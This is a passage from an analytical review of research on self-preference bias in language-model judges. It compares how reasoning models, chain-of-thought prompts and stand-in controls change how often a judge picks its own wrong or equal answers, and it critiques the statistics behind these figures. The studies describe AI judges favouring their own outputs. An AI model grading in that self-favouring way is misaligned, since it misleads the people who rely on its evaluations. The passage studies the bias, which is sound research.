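Some of the reasoning models' advantage could also come from randomness in their sampling. Suppose a judge has a 0.7 probability of picking its own wrong answer over the rival's, whichever order they appear in. If it always gives its most likely verdict, it picks itself in both orders, and its harmful rate is 100%. If it samples each verdict independently, it picks itself twice only 49% of the time, picks the rival twice 9% of the time, and contradicts itself the remaining 42%, which counts as a tie. Its measured rate is about half as high, although its preference is the same.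 Verdicts from real reasoning traces will rarely be this random. Prompted chain of thought used no randomness, so this objection does not apply to it.

### New answers as well as a new judge

The reasoning models judged their own answers, so their rates and the ordinary models' rates are based on different sets of errors. The errors in one set may be easier to recognise.

The results on MBPP+ suggest that this matters. The 32B reasoning model's harmful rate was 3.8% against Llama-3.2-1B and 2.3% against Phi-3.5. Nonzero rates that low are possible only if it failed at least 26 tasks that Llama-3.2-1B solved and at least 43 that Phi-3.5 solved. The ordinary Qwen model's rates are consistent with as few as 9 and 16 such tasks, respectively.

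A 32B reasoning model is unlikely to have made subtle programming mistakes on so many tasks that a 1B model could solve. Some of its answers may have been incomplete, or in a format that the test script could not run. Chen and colleagues do not describe these failures, so this is a guess. A judge can easily detect missing code, and it may call a tie if the code is sound and only the format is wrong. In both cases the harmful rate would be low without any improvement in judgement. Such failures may explain much of the fall from 30.1% to 5.4% on MBPP+, the most striking result in the table.

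On MMLU, the advantage of the reasoning models over prompted chain of thought depends on the rival. The following rates are averages over the five groups:

| Rival on MMLU | Direct answer | Prompted chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 9.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 95.3% | 93.7% | 79.7% |

On MMLU, about three quarters of the reasoning models' average advantage over prompted chain of thought comes from two rivals, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. When the rival was Llama-3.2-1B, prompted chain of thought made almost no difference to the self-preference rate, while the reasoning models had a clearly lower rate. When the rival was GPT-4o, prompted chain of thought more than halved the rate, and four of the five reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts with prompted chain of thought. GPT-4o is the strongest rival, so it probably supplies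 the most questions. If every question had the same weight, the reasoning models' advantage would shrink and might disappear.

The result is also limited to judges that see only finished answers, as most do in practice, because the traces were removed. A judge that could read the trace behind its own answer might find the faulty step more easily, or might follow it again.

Two further experiments would separate these effects. The first would have the reasoning models judge the ordinary models' answers, which would keep the errors fixed while changing the judge. This would test judging ability and not self-preference, because the reasoning models would no longer be judging their own work. The second would force a reasoning model to judge its own answers without a trace, which would isolate the effect of the trace. Chen and colleagues did not try this second experiment.

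### Newer reasoning models

The distilled models in this experiment are small by 2026 standards and learned to reason by imitating another model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* extends the measure to stronger models, including GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests. The judge read one program and decided whether it would pass a given test, rather than comparing two answers. The researchers knew the true result.

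The study divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failing programs by the rate at which it passes failing programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all models scores 1. GPT-5 scored 20.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.57 to 24.58, and GPT-oss-120B scored 5.97. Most of the ordinary Gemma, Llama and Qwen models scored between 0.8 and 1.6.

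A ratio of 20 may be less serious than it seems, because the denominator is small. GPT-5's verdicts were correct 97% of the time, so it rarely misjudged other models' programs. If a judge wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failing programs and 10% of its own, the ratio is 20, although the judge catches nine out of ten of its own failing programs. These results therefore resemble Chen and colleagues' findings on strong direct-answer judges, which made few errors but were prone to accept those they made.

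GPT-5's failures might also be unusually hard to detect. To check this, the researchers grouped programs by how accurately the study's twelve judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. Among the programs that were hardest to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still 13.74, while GPT-oss-120B's dropped to 1.13, with an interval that includes 1. Difficulty can therefore explain GPT-oss-120B's bias on these programs, but only part of GPT-5's.

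The two OpenAI models also favoured each other. GPT-5 wrongly passed GPT-oss-120B's failing programs about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B's ratio for GPT-5's programs was 8.95, higher than the 5.97 for its own. Shared mistakes explain this pattern better than self-recognition does, because a bias that came only from recognition should be strongest for a judge's own programs. Recognition may still contribute, however. When the researchers asked the nine open models in the study which programs they had written, the average ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own programs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not.

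Reasoning models also differ from one another on tasks without a checkable answer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B showed the strongest self-preference on requests for information, with a coefficient of 0.466. Two other reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and a later version of DeepSeek-R1, had coefficients close to zero on the same requests (0.036 and 0.037). Neither of these newer studies repeats the comparison of all three conditions, so Chen and colleagues' result for reasoning models is still based on the five distilled ones.

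## Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to judge any model's answers to that question. To tell these apart, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked whether the judge picked it just as often. This control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. When they gave some of the judges a chain-of-thought prompt and applied the same control, reasoning was associated with less self-preference on MMLU and MBPP+ but more on MATH-500.

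### Hard questions and guessing

Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who cannot solve a problem and then sees it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess, or rely on a superficial cue such as which option sounds more confident. A judge that guesses will pick its own wrong answer half the time, which looks like a harmful self-preference rate of 50%, but it would pick any other model's wrong answer just as often.

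Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest judges in the study, fits this description almost exactly. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it gave its own answer an average probability of 49.8% when that answer was the worse of the two. When the worse answer came from another model, it gave that answer 50.0%.

### How the control works

The control starts with a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right, and proceeds as follows:

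1. Find another model that also got the question wrong. Its answer is the stand-in.
2. Show the judge its own answer and the rival's, in both orders, and average the probability it gives to its own.
3. Show the judge the stand-in and the same rival answer, again in both orders, and average the probability it gives to the stand-in.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

If several models failed the question, the judge sees each of their answers and the researchers average the results. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that a gold panel or another outside model preferred the rival's answer. Over *N* questions,

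excess self-preference = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *k*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer on question *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the probability that it picks the stand-in. The following figures are invented:

| Question | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks the stand-in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
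| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

This judge has a harmful self-preference rate of 60% without the control. The control reduces it to five percentage points, because the judge picks other models' wrong answers nearly as often as its own.

A paired t-test then divides the mean difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*N*. Here the standard error is about six points, so four questions are too few to distinguish a five-point excess from zero.

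### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiments of four earlier studies, including that of Chen and colleagues, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. They report that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and that 51% of the original findings were still statistically significant.

The 10.4% is an average over very different judges. The plain mean of the published reductions for 50 combinations of judge and task (all except news summaries) is 89.5%, so the researchers probably calculated their 89.6% in a similar way. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge picked the stand-ins more often than its own answers, and these offset smaller reductions elsewhere. If every negative excess counts as zero, about 15% of the self-preference remains. More than half remained for Gemma-2-9B on AlpacaEval, where the rate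 was 43.5% and the excess was 22.9 points.

In a lay summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Roytburg and colleagues describe the result differently, claiming that real self-preference was absent in 89.6% of reported instances. That is hard to reconcile with half of the findings remaining significant, and the figure makes more sense as a share of the measured bias.

The control reduced self-preference on MATH-500 by an average of about 99%, but seven of the eleven judges still had a significant excess on MMLU. It also changed which judges looked most biased. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower rates before the control, at 25.8%, but the largest excess after it, at 10.3 points.

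The researchers also measured how undecided each judge was by the entropy of its votes, which is highest when the judge gives each answer a probability of one half. On failed questions, judges that were undecided about their own answers were usually undecided about the stand-ins too (correlation 0.85). This fits the idea that judges are uncertain because the question is difficult, not because they wrote one of the answers.

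A later paper, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cites this result as a reason to think that most reported self-preference may come from how studies measure it. The paper describes the cause of any that remains as contested.

### Equally wrong but not equally convincing

Two answers can both be wrong while one is much more persuasive. The control matches answers only by whether they lose to the rival's answer, so a difference in writing quality can look like favouritism or hide it.

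This effect could be large for the news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked the stand-ins 18 to 23 points more often than their own inferior summaries. GPT-4's stand-ins came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's own summaries, even though both lost to the same rival summary.

The same problem could make strong judges look more biased than they are. On MMLU, the excess rises with model size in every family. It goes from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5-72B, and from −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models may favour themselves more, as Roytburg and colleagues conclude, but they may also explain their wrong answers more convincingly than the smaller models that supply many of their stand-ins.

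Roytburg and colleagues defend their matching by showing that judges and their stand-ins had similar overall win rates, with a correlation of 0.85. Leaving out stand-ins from the judge's own family made little difference. They ran two further checks, one using only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in accuracy and the other using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The table gives the excess in points, averaged over MATH-500, MMLU and MBPP+, with standard errors in brackets for the individual judges.

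| Judge | All stand-ins | Two closest in accuracy | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Mean of the other eight judges | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.0 |

With stand-ins of similar accuracy, the excess shrinks for all three strong judges listed, and for two of them it is no longer distinguishable from zero. This is consistent with weaker stand-ins having inflated the excess, although the standard errors are large.

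The control uses only replacement answers that make the same wrong choice as the judge, which separates agreement with an answer from preference for its author. For example, if the correct option is B and the judge chose C, the control keeps only replacements that also chose C. The two answers then differ in their explanations but not in their conclusion, so if the judge still picks its own more often, agreement with C cannot be the reason.

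Eight of the eleven judges had no excess in this test, but the three in the table still had a clear excess. Something in the text of their answers must have made the difference. It could be a line of reasoning that the judge would follow itself, a familiar style, a recognisable author, or just a better explanation. The test requires matching answers, which is simple for multiple-choice questions and most mathematics problems. But two failing programs have no final answer to compare, and the description of the test does not explain how it handled code.

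These figures also disagree with the study's main results, where Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three tasks (1.4, 0.9 and 8.4 points). In this check, its average over the same tasks with all stand-ins is −6.8, so the two sets of results must come from different calculations or data. The comparison between kinds of stand-in is still informative, but the exact values are uncertain.

Another way to deal with unequal answers is to keep the answer the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares the rank a judge gives its own medical answer with the average rank other judges give it. Since all the judges read the same text, writing strong or persuasive answers doesn't by itself count as self-preference. But the comparison depends on the other judges being a fair standard. A judge that repeats the misconception that led to its answer will rank that answer higher than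 the other judges do, even if it doesn't favour itself as an author.

### Adding prompted chain of thought

Roytburg and colleagues applied the stand-in control to five ordinary instruction-tuned judges from Chen and colleagues' experiment, this time asking them to reason step by step before the verdict. The table compares these results with those for direct answers. The rates are the average probability, in percent, that the judge picked its own wrong answer, and the excess is in percentage points.

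| Task | Judge | Rate, direct | Rate, reasoned | Excess, direct | Excess, reasoned | Examples, direct / reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9 | 16.2 | −4.7 | −7.3 | 129 / 198 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | 29.4 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 50 / 176 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7 | 46.6 | 9.4 | 18.9 | 29 / 148 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7 | 45.9 | −2.8 | 18.4 | 28 / 122 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1 | 46.6 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 24 / 102 |
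| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 46.0 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 145 / 887 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 68.2 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 58 / 591 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 48.1 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 111 / 852 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0 | 69.6 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 70 / 785 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6 | 69.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 66 / 765 |
| MBPP+ | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 107 / 241 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7 | 26.8 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 63 / 196 |
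| | Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 27.0 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 73 / 235 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8 | 37.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 72 / 221 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3 | 30.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 56 / 219 |

Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent, and say that self-preference seems to rise for the Qwen models and on MMLU overall. That description fits the uncorrected rates better than the excess. On MMLU, the uncorrected rate rises for four of the five judges, but the excess falls for all five. The excess also falls for four judges on MBPP+, but rises for three on MATH-500. Among the nine results for Qwen models, the uncorrected rate rises in five and the excess in three.

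A fall in the excess can take a judge further from equal treatment. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was 12.2 points less likely to pick its own wrong answers on MMLU than other models' wrong answers, while its direct verdicts had treated the two almost equally. Reasoning brought the judges closer to equal treatment in nine of the fifteen cases.

### Why the rate and the excess move apart

Subtracting the excess from the rate gives the probability that a judge picks the stand-in. Averaged over the five judges, in percent:

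| Task | Own wrong answer, direct | Own wrong answer, reasoned | Stand-in, direct | Stand-in, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 37.8 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 28.4 |
| MMLU | 56.3 | 60.2 | 43.5 | 57.6 |
| MBPP+ | 30.9 | 28.7 | 26.1 | 26.6 |

On MMLU, the judges became worse at rejecting other models' wrong answers and no better at rejecting their own, so the gap between the two narrowed. On MATH-500, they became better at rejecting other models' wrong answers but hardly any better at rejecting their own, so the gap widened.

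This difference between the two tasks could arise if the judge solves the question again. A judge that repeats its old mistake will accept another model's wrong answer only if that answer contains the same mistake. Math problems have many possible wrong answers, so two models that are both wrong will often give different ones. An MMLU question has only three wrong options, so a stand-in will often have chosen the same one as the judge. The excess should therefore be larger on MATH-500 than on MMLU, and in the reasoned verdicts it is (8.5 points against less than 3). This does not explain why the judges picked stand-ins more often on MMLU after reasoning than before.

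The excess matters more when a judge ranks models, because it measures how far the judge tilts the ranking towards itself. When a model trains on its own verdicts, the rate matters more, because rewarding a wrong answer does harm even if the judge would have rewarded the same answer from another model.

### How far the two conditions can be compared

Each condition pairs the judge's own answer with the stand-in for the same question. But the reasoned verdicts cover many more examples than the direct ones, more than eleven times as many for Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU. Some of the change in the table may therefore come from differences in the questions, rivals or stand-ins.

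Part of the gap may be due to how failed questions were counted. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 MMLU questions, and a 32-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have failed 765 of them. The reasoned results pool all the rivals, so they probably count a failed question once for each rival that got it right. Those repeats would not be independent, and a test that treats them as independent would overstate how certain the results are.

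Several of the changes on MATH-500 are weak evidence, even if the published p-values are correct. The direct results there are based on as few as 24 examples. The p-values imply that the rise for Qwen2.5-14B, from −2.8 to 18.4 points, is at least about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rises for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B could be.

The largest fall on MMLU is also uncertain. For Llama-3.3-70B's direct verdicts, the main results give an excess of 23.3 points, but the study's breakdown by rival gives an average of 12.4. The excess is above 17.0 for only one of the seven rivals, so an overall excess of 23.3 would require nearly all the examples to come from that rival. If the true value is closer to 12, the fall to 9.7 is small.

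The weight given to each rival also affects the other MMLU results. If the direct results are averaged equally over the seven rivals, the five judges pick their own wrong answers 60.3% of the time, almost the same as the 60.2% with reasoning, so the apparent rise in the rate may come from the weighting. The average excess still falls, from 10.0 points to under 3, and still because the judges pick the stand-ins more often.

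With the same kind of prompt, Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference on MMLU fell from an average of 65.9% to 54.1%. The results may differ partly because the two studies treat contradictory verdicts differently. Chen and colleagues count them as ties, which do not add to the harmful rate, while Roytburg and colleagues average the two probabilities, which gives about 50%. If reasoning makes judges contradict themselves more often, the first measure will fall even when the second does not.

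A cleaner test would have each judge assess the same answers and stand-ins with and without reasoning. It would also apply the same-wrong-answer control to both sets of verdicts, since Roytburg and colleagues report that control only for direct ones. The control would be especially useful for judges that reason, because they may solve the question again and favour whichever answer matches their result. If their excess disappeared once the stand-ins gave the same wrong answer, the likely cause would be agreement with that answer. If it remained, the judges would have to be responding to something else in their own text.

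Roytburg and colleagues did not test reasoning models as judges, so their control does not show why Chen and colleagues found lower harmful rates in the distilled models. Those models may have shown less favouritism, or the mistakes may only have been easier for any judge to spot.

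## Open-ended tasks

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so showing that a judge over-rated its own answer requires an estimate of how good the answer was. Two studies made such estimates and included reasoning models among their judges. Neither found the clear fall in self-preference that Chen and colleagues reported for mathematics and code, though both were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In a smaller but more informative experiment within the second study, four judges assessed the same answers with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, and the prompt reduced self-preference in three of the four.

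### Estimating quality with other models

Suppose a judge picks its own answers in 60% of pairs, and a gold panel picks those same answers in 55%. The five-point gap measures how far the judge's taste departs from the panel's, which equals self-preference only if the panel is neutral. If the panel's members like short answers and the judge writes long ones, part of the gap comes from the panel's dislike of length. If the panel and the judge share a taste, the gap understates self-preference.

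Random errors also distort the gap, because they pull a win rate towards 50%. If a judge chooses at random and the panel picks the judge's own answers only 10% of the time, the gap is 40 points even without favouritism.

*Beyond the Surface* sets out the measure formally. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own. The judge picks itself with probability σ(δ + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased panel would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The score is the average difference over all requests:

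score = E[σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ)] ≈ E[σ′(δ)] × E[*b*]

The approximation holds when *b* is small and unrelated to δ. The slope σ′(δ) equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that an unbiased judge would pick the answer. The slope is 0.25 when the two answers are equally good and about 0.07 when *p* is 0.92. The same bias therefore produces a score less than a third as large when the judge's own answers are nearly always better than when the two answers are equally good.

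In the experiments, the judge's win rate is the share of requests on which it gave its own answer the higher probability, averaged over both orders of the answers. The score is this rate minus the panel's win rate for the same answers.

### Three models built on Qwen2.5-32B

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning by comparing three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One was the ordinary instruction-tuned version, one was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the third was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model. Each judged its own answers to 500 AlpacaEval requests against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The last column gives the score as a number of requests.

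| Judge | Win rate from the panel | Win rate from itself | Score | Net difference in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 60.2% | 62.8% | 2.6 points | 13 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 49.0% | 53.8% | 4.8 points | 24 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.4% | 93.0% | 0.6 points | 3 |

One reasoning model scored higher than the ordinary model and the other scored lower. *Beyond the Surface* compares a reasoning model's score of 4.8 with a score of 2.6 for Qwen2.5-72B to show that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased, but the table lists 2.6 as the 32B model's score. Against the same Llama rival, the 72B model gave itself 52.3% and the panel gave it 54.5%, so its score was −2.2.

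The sampling error depends on how often the judge and the panel disagreed, because requests on which they agreed add nothing to the score. If *d* is the share of requests on which they disagreed and *D* is the score as a fraction, then

standard error = √((*d* − *D*²)/500)

The paper doesn't report *d*. If the judge and the panel disagreed on a quarter of requests, the standard error would be 2.2 points. The 95% interval would then run from about −1.8 to 7.0 for the ordinary model and from 0.4 to 9.2 for the distilled one. QwQ could have disagreed with the panel on at most 73 requests, because the panel preferred Llama's answer on only 38 and QwQ did so on only 35. If they disagreed on 50, QwQ's interval would be about −2.2 to 3.4.

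The ordinary model's 2.6 would be distinguishable from zero only if the model disagreed with the panel on fewer than about 9% of requests, which is unlikely for open-ended answers. The distilled model's 4.8 would be distinguishable from zero at any disagreement rate below about 30%, so this model probably favoured itself by the panel's standard.

The differences between the models are less certain. Under the same assumption, the distilled model scored 2.2 points above the ordinary one (standard error about 3.2) and 4.2 points above QwQ (standard error about 2.6). The second gap would reach two standard errors if the judges disagreed with the panel much less often than assumed. Otherwise, 500 requests are too few to rank the three models.

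### Why QwQ's score is hard to compare

QwQ's answers were so much better than Llama's that the panel chose them 92.4% of the time. QwQ's self-preference score therefore could not have exceeded 7.6 points, even if QwQ had picked its own answers every time.

One way to adjust for this is to estimate *b* from the win rates, making the simplifying assumption that the quality gap was the same for every request. That gives about 0.11 for the ordinary model, 0.19 for the distilled one and 0.09 for QwQ. QwQ's score was less than a quarter of the ordinary model's, but its estimated bias is about four fifths as large.

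Random errors could also have lowered QwQ's score. If it had reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the win rate it gave its own answers would have fallen by about 4 points, which would hide a bias of similar size. Random errors would hardly have moved the distilled model's win rate, because its answers won about half the time.

A small score doesn't mean that QwQ recognised its worse answers, either. The panel preferred Llama's answer on 38 requests, and QwQ picked Llama's on 35. The published win rates are consistent with a rate of harmful self-preference anywhere from 8%, if those 35 requests were all among the 38, to 100%, if none were.

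Guessing can inflate a weak judge's self-preference score. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against the same Llama model, about what a judge would score by choosing at random when its own answers nearly always lose. Roytburg and colleagues attribute most reported self-preference to such poor judgement, and comparison with the gold panel cannot separate it from favouritism. The score falls as model size increases, to 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B, but this may therefore reflect better judgement more than less favouritism.

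### How far the panel can be trusted

To check the panel, human annotators compared the answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 requests. They picked the same answer as the panel 74% of the time (95% interval roughly 65% to 83%). Both the annotators and the panel preferred the larger model's answer on about two thirds of requests, so they would have agreed 54% of the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of 0.43.

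The overall win rates were closer, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. This is encouraging because the score uses only overall win rates. But a three-point error in the panel's win rate would be larger than the ordinary model's whole score. The disagreements might also cancel out less for answers in a style that the panel particularly likes or dislikes, and the check included no answers by Qwen or by a reasoning model.

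The distilled model was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and one of the three panel members, DeepSeek-V3, comes from the same company. If DeepSeek-V3 favours answers that resemble DeepSeek-R1's, the panel's 49.0% is too high and the distilled model's true score is above 4.8. The researchers chose judges from families outside the panel to avoid such links, but distillation links models across families.

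### Whether the reasoning models reasoned before judging

It is not even clear whether these judges wrote a reasoning trace. The judging prompt asks for only A or B, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters. For the reasoning models, *Beyond the Surface* adds only that the researchers removed the reasoning content and kept the final answer "for judgment".

This could mean that the researchers removed the traces from the answers under comparison, as Chen and colleagues did, or that the models reasoned before each verdict and the researchers kept only the letter. If they read the probabilities at the first token of the reply, the reasoning models judged without reasoning first, and the experiment tested the effect of reasoning training alone. If they read them after the trace, it tested the combined effect of training and trace. The method description and printed prompts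 don't show what the researchers did, so these scores are not evidence for or against the idea that a trace reduces self-preference.

Two other experiments in the paper suggest why reasoning might have less to correct on open-ended tasks. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style while keeping their content. The bias score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when both answers were in an "attractive" style, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 when both were humorous. Some of the bias therefore came from wording, and further reasoning would not expose a preference for a style as a mistake.

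In the second, the researchers trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The resulting models scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, while the instruction-tuned versions released by Meta and Alibaba scored 6.1 and 7.6. The shared training probably made the two models' answers and standards more alike. A reasoning model has had extra training of its own, which could change which answers it prefers as well as how long it reasons.

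### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compares only answers that seem equally good, which avoids the ceiling that limits QwQ's score. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. Two outside models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the researchers averaged the scores. Two answers to the same request formed an equal-quality pair if their averages differed by no more than 0.25.

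One such pair answered a question about cleaning a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer scored 9.25 and Kimi-K2-Thinking's scored 9.375. Both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around the showerhead, and they differed only in presentation and optional tips.

Each judge then compared its own answer with every answer matched to it, in both orders. The study calculates

coefficient = share of pairs in which the judge picks itself in both orders − baseline

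The baseline uses pairs of other models' answers that are equal in quality to the judge's own. The researchers designate one answer in each pair as the target and record how often the judge picks it in both presentation orders. A coefficient of 0.10 means that the judge picks its own answer in both orders ten percentage points more often than it picks the target.

The matching is approximate. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. As a check, the researchers deliberately chose 1,000 answers with close scores, and three experts grouped them by quality. The experts' groups and the automatic method agreed on whether two answers were equal 79.8% of the time. The exact margin seems to matter little, since the highest coefficient in the study stayed between 0.27 and 0.34 when the researchers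 varied the margin from 0 to 0.75.

A larger problem is that the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. The target is arbitrary, so each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, and preferences for a style cancel out of the baseline. Subtracting it therefore does not remove those preferences, although the researchers say it does.

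Like the gold-panel score, the coefficient can't distinguish a judge that favours its own answers because they are its own from one that favours the kind of answer it writes. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. Its verdicts never depend on the order of the answers, so its baseline is 0.50. If its own answer is longer in 70% of the pairs, its coefficient is 0.20, even though authorship doesn't affect its verdicts.

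### Qwen3 with and without thinking

The study's most striking figures for a reasoning model belong to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, with coefficients of 0.540 on requests for explanations and 0.466 on requests for information. The researchers suggest that stronger reasoning may reinforce a model's overconfidence in its own solutions. Alibaba also released an ordinary version of this model, and the study tested it too, which allows a comparison over all requests:

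| | Thinking version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Picks itself in both orders | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| Baseline | 35.2% | 41.5% |
| Coefficient | 0.124 | 0.090 |
| Picks the better answer when quality clearly differs | 85% | 86% |

The thinking version's coefficient is 0.034 higher than the ordinary version's, which is only about one standard error. The thinking version picked its own answer slightly less often, but its coefficient is higher because its baseline is lower. The baseline is lower because its verdicts depended more on the order of the answers. On pairs of other models' answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders in about 70% of cases, while the ordinary version did so in 83%.

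The higher coefficient may still partly reflect a slightly stronger self-preference in the thinking version when it had a stable preference. If each version was as consistent on pairs that included its own answer, the thinking version picked itself in about 68% of its consistent verdicts and the ordinary version in about 61%. The data are too limited to establish that this difference is real.

The overall coefficient of 0.124 is also hard to reconcile with the much larger coefficients for particular tasks. Requests for text, information and explanations made up 86 of the 100 requests, and the thinking version's coefficients on them were 0.336, 0.466 and 0.540. If every request had equal weight, the other 14 would need an average coefficient of about −1.7 for the overall figure to be 0.124, but the lowest possible value is −0.5, because the baseline cannot exceed 0.5. Requests contribute different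 numbers of pairs, but unequal weights are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

A second table in the paper gives the thinking version 0.86 on text generation, 0.54 on information and 0.47 on explanations, swapping the last two values from the first table. The task figures for LongCat-Flash-Chat and DeepSeek-V3.2, two models with high self-preference, fit their overall figures well. Some of the reasoning models' task figures may come from a different run or calculation. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the overall 0.124 is the safer figure.

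The thinking version ranks fifth by that figure. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a chat model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest coefficient at 0.307, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.226 and two ordinary Gemma 3 models at 0.181 and 0.152. So strong self-preference doesn't require a reasoning model. The study recorded only the letter each judge chose, so it didn't measure overconfidence, which would require comparing how sure a judge was with how often it was right.

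It is also unclear whether the thinking version reasoned before it judged. As in the gold-panel study, the prompt asked for a single letter and no explanation, and the paper doesn't report the reasoning settings. A model of this type normally writes a reasoning trace whatever the prompt asks for, so this one probably did, but a short output limit could have cut the trace off.

### Two reasoning models that judged at chance

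Before accepting any coefficient, the researchers tested whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer. They drew 100 pairs per judge in which the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer in 55% of them and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 51%, neither reliably above chance. The researchers therefore treated the two judges' overall coefficients, −0.097 and −0.102, as practically meaningless, although negative values would otherwise mean that the judges favoured other models' answers.

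A real lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, picked the better answer 77% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking also picked their own answers in both orders in fewer than 1% of the equal-quality pairs, while a judge choosing at random would do so in 25%. They may have chosen almost entirely by the order of the answers. It is also possible that they reached the output limit while still writing their traces, so the script recorded something other than their verdicts. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe how incomplete replies were handled.

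Their task figures are also unreliable. The values near zero for requests for information (0.037 and 0.036) conflict with the paper's other table, which gives −0.09 and −0.10. Neither set shows that these models are impartial.

Llama-3.2-3B shows why a coefficient near zero needs this check. Its coefficient was −0.001, the closest to zero of all twenty models. But it picked its own answer in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and the arbitrary target in both orders in 0.7%, so its verdicts depended almost entirely on the order of the answers.

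Of the three models in the study that are clearly reasoning models, only the thinking version of Qwen3 gave usable verdicts. One pair of related models is not enough to show whether reasoning training raises or lowers self-preference on open-ended tasks.

### The same judges with a chain-of-thought prompt

The study's comparison of prompts holds more constant, because it uses the same judges and matching rule throughout. The researchers had the four judges with the highest coefficients reassess their equal-quality pairs, this time explaining their reasoning before the verdict. Neither a different model nor an easier set of mistakes can therefore explain a change. A third prompt told the judge to compare the answers on five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) before deciding.

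| Judge | Direct answer | Prompted chain of thought | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.307 | 0.211 | 0.092 |
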